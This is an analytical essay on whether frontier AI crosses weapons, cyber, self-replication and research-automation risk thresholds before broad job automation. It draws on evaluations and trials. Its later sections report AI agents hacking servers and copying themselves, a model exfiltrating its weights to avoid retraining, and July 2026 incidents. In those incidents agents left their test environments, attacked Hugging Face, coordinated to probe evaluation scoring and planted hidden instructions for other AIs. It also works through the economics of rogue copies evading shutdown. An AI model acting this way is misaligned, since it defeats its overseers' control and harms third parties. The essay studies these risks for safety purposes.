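The weapons thresholds mostly describe the kind of person a model would help. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the model has to provide more help than the tools available in 2021 could. Anthropic's example for CB-1 is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its example for CB-2 is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, that team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

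No level in the table depends on how many jobs AI can do. The Critical level for cyber and the second route to Critical in biology do require a lot of autonomy, and the Charter likewise describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems". But each requires it in only one field, so a model could meet either one without being able to do jobs in other fields, such as payroll.

Many of the placements are precautionary. Anthropic said in its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 that it released the model under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applies similar reasoning to CB-1. Strong general performance and expert test results would put Mythos 5 at that level unless there were compelling evidence against it. Anthropic later treated Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models too.

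OpenAI began with a precaution with Astra too. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model to reach that level.

The date of a placement is therefore a rough guide to when a model became dangerous. Precaution tends to make the date too early, but weak testing can make it too late by missing some of what the model can do.

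Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it published the report on Mythos 5, and said the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. But the new standard, replacing a world-leading specialist, sounds harder to meet than assisting a team that already has experts. A model that falls just short of it might therefore have met the earlier threshold.

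### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

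The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with some harm, no benefit, or more than a doubling of the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as provisional.

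So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result can't rule out uplift large enough to matter, but it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months.

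The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, presumably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching somebody do it. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and beginners often couldn't spot errors that a specialist might have noticed. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were correct no more often than the other group's.

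The trial included Claude Opus 4, so the results are directly relevant to Anthropic's decision to give that model stricter safeguards. They fit a decision made as a precaution better than a confident claim that the model had made novices dangerous. They don't show that the precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide months before anyone had the data, and the trial did not settle whether there were large effects on the full sequence.

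No comparable public trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Newer models do very well on written tests. Mythos 5, for example, scored 0.56 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. But models were already beating experts on biology tests when Hong and colleagues began their trial, which exposed, among other things, a gap between test scores and laboratory results.

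### Help for people who are already experts

The evidence of uplift is stronger for trained scientists. In an Anthropic exercise on a beneficial problem in plant pathology, teams of two generalist biologists with PhDs used Mythos 5 for two days and did better overall than teams of specialists in plant disease. The graders thought their output represented 40 to 95 days of work. This fits the formula at the start of the section, since the generalists could already do most of the job and the model supplied much of the specialist knowledge.

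Anthropic nevertheless judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold. The model was good at recombining published ideas but rarely produced one that reviewers thought was new. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it gave optimistic timelines that it withdrew when reviewers pressed. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. It said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

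An outside assessment of its successor, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the newer model is probably also below CB-2 but criticizes the process. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the result. Because the judgment was so subjective, a different panel could plausibly have reached the opposite conclusion.

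### A simulated attack on a company network

Researchers can test a cyberattack from beginning to end without endangering anyone, because all of it takes place on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

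In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

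Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six successes with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. The apparent doubling between April and May could therefore be luck, although the success on Cooling Tower suggests that the newer version was better.

A model that succeeds at routine tasks only 30 per cent of the time would be too unreliable for most jobs, but it can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83 per cent. Repeated attempts help only while failures have few consequences for the attacker, and on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the people guarding it.

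The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI gave the model network access at the start and didn't penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once someone has given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones, so success on The Last Ones doesn't show that a model has reached either. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery of useful vulnerabilities, which this simulation wasn't designed to measure.

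The simulations may also understate what models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text a model could process in each attempt, so an attacker with more money could have gone further. In September 2026 Anthropic described two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Evidence about real targets has to come from elsewhere, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into organisations.

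Even a reliable attack on a small company would fall far short of a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to hit many companies at once or disable something millions of people depend on, such as a power grid, and grid operators usually have security staff.

### Physical bottlenecks and defensive use

Even if all of these results are correct, catastrophe could still be a long way off, because weapons require physical work and defenders can use AI too. Only the physical work is relevant to whether a model has crossed the risk threshold, since defences don't change what the model can do.

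The argument that physical work is a bottleneck is strong in biology, at least for lone beginners. Most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Anthropic had non-experts plan an attack with help from Mythos 5. The non-experts reported that it helped least with acquiring materials and with production, and every plan had critical gaps.

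By a rough calculation, the bottleneck limits novice uplift to about two more successes for every hundred people who try. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated that AI improved success on the core sequence by a factor of about 1.3, again with an interval that includes no effect, and 6.6 per cent of those without AI succeeded. Very few people try to make a biological weapon, so the expected number of extra successes would be small, but a single success with a pathogen that spreads could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

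The bottleneck is weaker for a group that includes an experienced laboratory worker, because $H$ already includes the physical skills. CB-2 describes this situation. Evidence that novices struggle with cell cultures is a poor guide to what a well-funded team of biologists could do with a model that replaced the one specialist it couldn't hire.

Cyberattacks face hardly any physical bottleneck, so more depends on the defenders. Anthropic has given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that protect critical software. The public gets Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model but passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker one. OpenAI also wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

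This head start is valuable but temporary. AISI expects that access to capabilities which companies now control may spread over time, through theft or because another developer releases a similar model with fewer restrictions. Even after a flaw is found and repaired, each organisation that uses the software still has to install the repair. Defenders are slower still in biology, because vaccines have to be physically delivered.

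The physical bottleneck may keep the biological and economic thresholds together, depending on what removes it. General-purpose robots capable of delicate laboratory work could probably also do a large share of other manual jobs. In that case, AI might become able to guide a novice all the way to a weapon at about the time it could do most paid work. Specialised laboratory equipment that a model can operate could remove the bottleneck much earlier, with almost no effect on work outside laboratories.

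## Can AI sustain and copy itself before it can do most jobs?

An AI system that could obtain its own computers, copy itself onto them and keep running wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, whereas weapons uplift requires a person who wants a weapon. The system could also go on acting after its developer decided to shut it down. It might support itself with a single marketable skill, or with none if it could steal what it needed.

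### The abilities that replication needs

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, its weights, and the software that runs them. To replicate, an AI system has to obtain the weights and chips powerful enough to run them. It can pay for the chips, steal them or be given them. It then has to set up a working copy and keep it running while people try to find it and switch it off.

AISI tests these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that it published in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent.

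AISI nevertheless thought these models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If a model succeeded at each of four independent stages 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four in only about 13 per cent of attempts. With the same average but uneven skills, such as 90 per cent success at two stages and 30 per cent at the other two, that falls to 7 per cent. The models AISI tested were uneven in this way. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping access to them.

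*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence on models released up to mid-2025. It rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. RepliBench's result was negative, but in the study by Pan and colleagues, an AI system copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the destination computer. Both results could easily be right, because a model may be good at installing a copy but bad at finding a computer to put it on.

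### Copying from one machine to another

More recent tests combine hacking and copying. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety group Palisade Research told AI agents to take control of a vulnerable server and install a working language model on it. Agents running on several versions of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead.

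The table gives results for the Claude and Qwen models on the first server, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
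| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be luck. With 36 runs each, the results are compatible with true rates of about 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Opus 4 could already take control of the server every time. It usually failed at the next step, which was to move more than 100 gigabytes of weights and get the model running. Most of the gain over those nine months was therefore in system administration, which is an ordinary paid job. A measure of how well AI does that job might track its ability to replicate quite closely, even if a measure covering most jobs did not.

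In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes and required one instruction from a person. The researchers then stopped it.

Air and colleagues made the servers easy targets, with one simple flaw each and no defences, and told the agents where to find them. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly". He thinks that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would make the AI very easy to notice. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine at organisations that run AI models, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

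Newer tests by Anthropic offer similar evidence, with similar limits. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes simplified tests, with some security steps removed, in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process. Reuters also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) struggled to complete it. This is consistent with the Palisade result for Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and failed two times in three. KSL reports that Anthropic also suggested small models may be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens.

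### What independence costs

Replication is partly an economic threshold, because a system that pays its own way has to earn at least as much as it costs to run. Air and colleagues give a cloud price of 5 to 8 dollars an hour for two H100s, a common type of AI chip. A large model that needed eight of them would therefore cost 20 to 32 dollars an hour. At the lower price, running 10,000 copies for a year would cost

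$$10{,}000 \times 20 \times 8{,}760 \approx 1.75\ \text{billion dollars}.$$

If gross world product is roughly 115 trillion dollars, this is about 0.0015 per cent of it. An official watching world output, or even employment, could not detect such a population.

Each copy would have to earn 20 dollars per hour of running time. A system that was good at one kind of online work might manage that while failing at most other jobs. The market for that work would have to be worth at least 1.75 billion dollars a year to support all 10,000 copies, but only 17.5 million to support 100. Smaller models cost less to run. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one older chip at 1 or 2 dollars an hour, so 10,000 copies would cost 88 to 175 million dollars a year, although customers would probably pay less for their work.

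A rogue AI might find it harder to support itself through honest work than these figures suggest. If AI companies sold equally capable models at close to the cost of running them, a rogue copy would have to match their prices without a brand, a bank account in its own name or customers who trusted it, and its profit margin could shrink to nothing. A rogue system could therefore find it harder to support itself as AI spreads through the economy, and its best chance might come well before AI does most jobs.

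A system that steals computing power doesn't have to earn money. The agents in the Palisade experiments took over machines that somebody else was paying for. People might also give a system money or chips, knowingly or not. A hidden copy inside an AI company's data centre would have no bills and could use some of the best chips in the world.

An agent may not need a copy of its own weights. It could copy only its instructions and stored memories, then buy access to a commercial model. This requires much less skill and hardware than running the weights itself, but the company selling access could close the account.

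### Staying ahead of the people who want to stop it

In November 2024, METR published its rogue replication threat model, which treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat. RepliBench tests individual skills, but METR's scenario requires agents to combine these skills over a long period while people try to stop them.

Air and colleagues describe several obstacles to an AI copying itself. A company's model would first have to get its weights out or build a substitute. The most capable models also need a lot of specialised hardware. An agent that relied on stolen computing power would have to find reachable, poorly protected servers with suitable chips. The researchers think this is probably the main bottleneck today, but they didn't test whether agents could find such servers on the open internet.

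A simple calculation shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose each copy makes $n$ attempts to replicate before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The population grows only if

$$np > 1.$$

In the later rounds of the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 to 9 per cent of attempts. At 6 per cent, each copy would need at least 17 attempts to produce one new copy on average. A replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. At 60 minutes each, a copy that went unnoticed for ten days could make 240 attempts and produce about 14 new copies. But if it could find only five suitable servers and tried each once, it would produce 0.3 copies on average, and the population would die out.

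Earning money and running servers are ordinary work, so AI is likely to get better at them as it gets better at jobs in general. But a self-replicating system would also have to hide from investigators, and few employees work against skilled opponents who are trying to stop them. A system could therefore be excellent at most office jobs and still get caught within a day. Replication could come after the economic threshold, even though it requires far fewer skills than doing most jobs.

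### Unauthorised action in 2026

Most of the tests above measure whether a system can replicate when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. AISI's 2025 report found no evidence that models had tried to replicate unprompted, but some experiments have produced attempts under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

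An agent could also copy itself just to finish its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must keep an online service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. Making more copies of itself is one obvious way for the agent to keep the service up, whether or not it wants to survive.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

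AISI had its own incident that month. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, one agent used outside online services in ways that broke the test's rules. AISI also described attempts to persuade real people to run malicious code, and an attempt to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. Separate agents appeared to collaborate by reusing material that others had left in public. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at the company Secure, called this goal-seeking behaviour and said it wasn't a loss of control in the popular sense.

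The incidents are strong evidence that agents can act outside their limits without anyone asking them to, and the OpenAI case shows that hundreds can do so together. They are much weaker evidence of lasting independence, because the agents ran on computers that OpenAI and AISI provided and didn't have to find a way to pay for themselves. To show independence, they would have had to keep running after their developers cut off those computers. The attack on Hugging Face does suggest that detection can be slow. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

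### Would a self-sustaining population be catastrophic?

Air and colleagues warn that a replicating AI population would have no single off switch. That alone wouldn't necessarily enable it to cause a catastrophe, and researchers disagree about how much more it would need.

Sceptics argue that replication takes relatively little skill. A decent software engineer can rent servers and keep a program running, while the more plausible ways for AI to take over require expert or superhuman hacking. Rogue copies would also have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies. The 10,000 large copies in the earlier example would need 80,000 chips, and the more chips they acquired, the easier they would be to find. Unless the copies improved themselves as fast as the companies improved their models, they would soon be out of date, and defenders could use the newer models against them. Anthropic and OpenAI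 no longer treat replication alone as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

Other researchers reply that a rogue population could do damage without keeping up with the companies. It could survive as many small, separate groups, like the criminal and insurgent networks that police rarely eliminate. Its developer would also be unable to monitor it. A copy with its refusals removed could help anyone who asked, or keep attempting an attack until it succeeded. Replication might then make a model with moderate cyber skills much more dangerous, although it couldn't give the model skills it lacked.

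The disagreement is strongest over what would happen if governments tried to slow AI development. Rogue copies wouldn't obey an agreement to pause, and they could use the time to catch up. Sceptics answer that governments strong enough to enforce a pause could also keep most chips away from rogue systems. That seems right for new chips, which come from a small number of manufacturers. It is less convincing for the many chips already in offices and homes around the world, because a government might not know where those are.

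Replication tests could still help rule out some dangers. If a system clearly can't stay hidden and keep itself running, it probably can't threaten anyone as an independent agent. But it might do serious harm from inside the company that built it, because there it would already have access to computers, code and staff.

The long-term danger from a population of AI copies depends heavily on whether it could do AI research. Copies that couldn't improve themselves would fall further behind newer AI systems every year. But even a small population that survived a pause and could train better successors might become much more capable before anyone found it.

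## Will AI research be automated before the rest of the economy?

AI companies are deliberately trying to automate AI research, using far more chips than a rogue population of AIs could get. The companies treat this automation as a risk threshold because it could leave people less time to notice and handle every other danger.

Suppose a model shows partial skill at something dangerous, and full skill is two years away at the usual pace of progress. If research runs twice as fast, full skill is one year away, and if it runs five times as fast, about five months. Many safeguards can't speed up to match. For example, the trial of novices in a virology laboratory needed eight weeks of bench work, and its results on models from mid-2025 appeared only in 2026. At five times the usual pace, those models would have been out of date long before the results appeared.

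Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that regulators and courts might fall behind, and that a company with a small technical lead could quickly become much more powerful than its rivals.

Faster research could also produce better safeguards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety too, but acknowledges that safety may not keep pace. Whether it does depends largely on how companies divide their resources. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety during a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

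### A change too small for labour statistics

The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. If AI took over the work of 10,000 AI researchers, about 0.006 per cent of those jobs would be affected. The government publishes the unemployment rate to a tenth of a percentage point, and about 170,000 more people would have to become unemployed to raise it by that much.

The researchers might keep their jobs, because companies could have them direct AI agents instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so someone tracking employment in AI research would have seen rapid growth.

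### Risk thresholds written as job descriptions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for research automation. The table paraphrases the thresholds in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks and Anthropic's 2026 policy.

| Company | Threshold in terms of work | Threshold in terms of speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: an agent better than human research scientists | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
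| Anthropic | AI can substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

The thresholds in the middle column are economic thresholds for a single occupation. Google DeepMind's includes a condition about cost, similar to the one in the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence. For this one danger, a company can therefore learn something about risk by measuring labour, as long as it is the labour of AI researchers.

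AI could meet the conditions for speed and work at different times. It might double the pace of progress while people still did the hardest part of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for missing this possibility, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. AI could also replace every researcher without speeding up progress much, if a shortage of chips were holding research back.

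Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and found that it met neither condition. The model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers", and Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The second finding may be out of date. According to Globaïa, a science-communication group, METR estimated in a report dated 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. That would meet Anthropic's threshold only if the faster pace lasts long enough and AI caused enough of it, since more chips and staff also speed up research.

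### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI led or collaborated with people. Anthropic found no area of its AI research at AL5.

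The rise is steep enough to take seriously, but the index is an uncertain measure. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge work done by AI.

Leading 26 per cent of the work also doesn't make research 26 per cent faster. Suppose, generously, that the tasks Claude leads now take no time at all, that they used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time, and that nothing else has changed. Research would then run at

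$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times its old speed. Doubling the speed this way would mean eliminating half of the work. In reality, AI also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead, while supervising it takes time, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though an agent doesn't necessarily accomplish in eight hours what a person would. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

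These agents still need a lot of help. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

The best outside test used research questions with no obvious score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

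Both of the AI agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was much worse. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers found serious flaws in the papers, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

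Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. One experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and had similar problems, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model, though stronger models have come out since.

It is also unclear how much the missing skill matters. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving scores on a known measure, which agents already do well. If most of it comes from improving scores, an AI system that can't write a decent conference paper could still greatly speed up AI development.

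### Can the improvement sustain itself?

Better AI could improve the algorithms used to train AI, and those algorithms would produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips. Automating research wouldn't guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

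They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Let $r$ be the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and let $q$ be the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. From past models, they estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if

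$$q \times r \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The estimate for $q$ is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The threshold for $r$ is then about 0.15, or 15 per cent more research effort per point.

Doubling efficiency would raise capability by about 4.5 points, and the better models would have to double research effort to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that $r$ has recently been about 9 per cent, so those 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about 48 per cent.

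Cunningham and colleagues base their 9 per cent on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The ECI rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when there was no clear evidence of any gain, and Claude Opus 4.8, so the logarithmic gain per point is $\ln 4 / 16$, or about 0.09. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

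That margin depends heavily on $q$. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, $q$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of $r$. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

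The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each additional point is increasing. Their calculation is therefore only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, and it doesn't rule out that the acceleration will begin soon.

The loop could speed up without much effect on the economy, because it requires only the skills that improve AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and economic output depends on broader ones. Progress might be fast in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and stay slow in messier work. They consider this uneven progress more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The speedup might not last, though, because AI could quickly perfect one part of the training process and then be limited by another part that it can't improve.

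### Why broad automation might come first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will change the economy long before it takes over research. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they expect companies to earn far more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research.

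They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that AI could do only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks through abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The others require skills such as handling equipment, coordinating with colleagues or managing long projects. An AI system that could do all of that could do most other jobs too. They therefore expect AI to cause several disruptive waves of job losses before it transforms the world, rather than to "first automate science, then automate everything else". If they are right, an economic threshold would give plenty of warning.

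Even if their argument about value is correct, it is weak evidence about the order in which work will be automated. An AI company may earn most of its money from automating office work and still automate its own research first. It has a strong motive and good data on how the research is done, needs no customer's permission, and can tolerate mistakes that a bank couldn't.

Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. But Erdil and Barnett's point about managing long projects still applies, and it fits Kirgis and colleagues' finding that the agents they studied failed at judging their own work and abandoning bad ideas. Those skills are useful in many jobs. If AI research can't be fully automated without them, full automation may well arrive at about the same time as AI that can do most office work.

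AI research is already being partly automated ahead of most of the economy. Anthropic reports that AI leads about a quarter of its research, while in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. Because Anthropic is one of the world's fastest adopters of AI and the survey covers a broad range of ordinary firms, the comparison is better evidence about adoption than about what AI can do.

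Erdil and Barnett have another argument, about bottlenecks. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. In American manufacturing, economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.7. Suppose the same figure holds for research labour $L$ and experimental computing $E$ in AI, and give the two equal weight. Research output is then

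$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-3/7} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{-3/7}\right)^{-7/3}.$$

If both start at 1 and a company adds unlimited AI researchers but no chips, $R$ cannot exceed $2^{7/3}$, or about 5. Erdil and Barnett reasonably conclude that such a bottleneck would stop an explosion driven by software alone, although they say nobody has a good estimate of how strong it is in AI research.

A fivefold limit still allows a lot of acceleration. If progress rose in proportion to research output, half of that increase would meet Anthropic's condition of a doubling, and all of it would match the speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold for as long as it lasted. A bottleneck can therefore prevent runaway growth and still leave safety teams with a fraction of the time they expected.

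### Models that companies use but don't sell

A company can use a model for its own research before selling access to it, or without ever doing so. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues warned that AI companies would first use the most advanced systems internally, with little outside oversight. Customers can't buy a model kept in-house, so its abilities don't show up in sales, prices or other firms' productivity.

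Anthropic took this course with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the company decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The report on that model also included the survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Unreleased models also affect measurements of progress. According to Globaïa, METR's figure for the benchmark trend at Anthropic was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer models that the company hadn't released.

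As a model gets better at research, a company has more reason to keep it for its own use. The chips that serve paying customers could instead run thousands of AI researchers. If the research is worth more than the lost sales, the company's revenue could level off just as its models become more dangerous. The company still needs money to buy chips, which limits how much revenue it can give up. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, largely fund the leading companies, so this limit may be loose.

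Standard benchmarks don't solve the problem, even when outsiders can test the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that these benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

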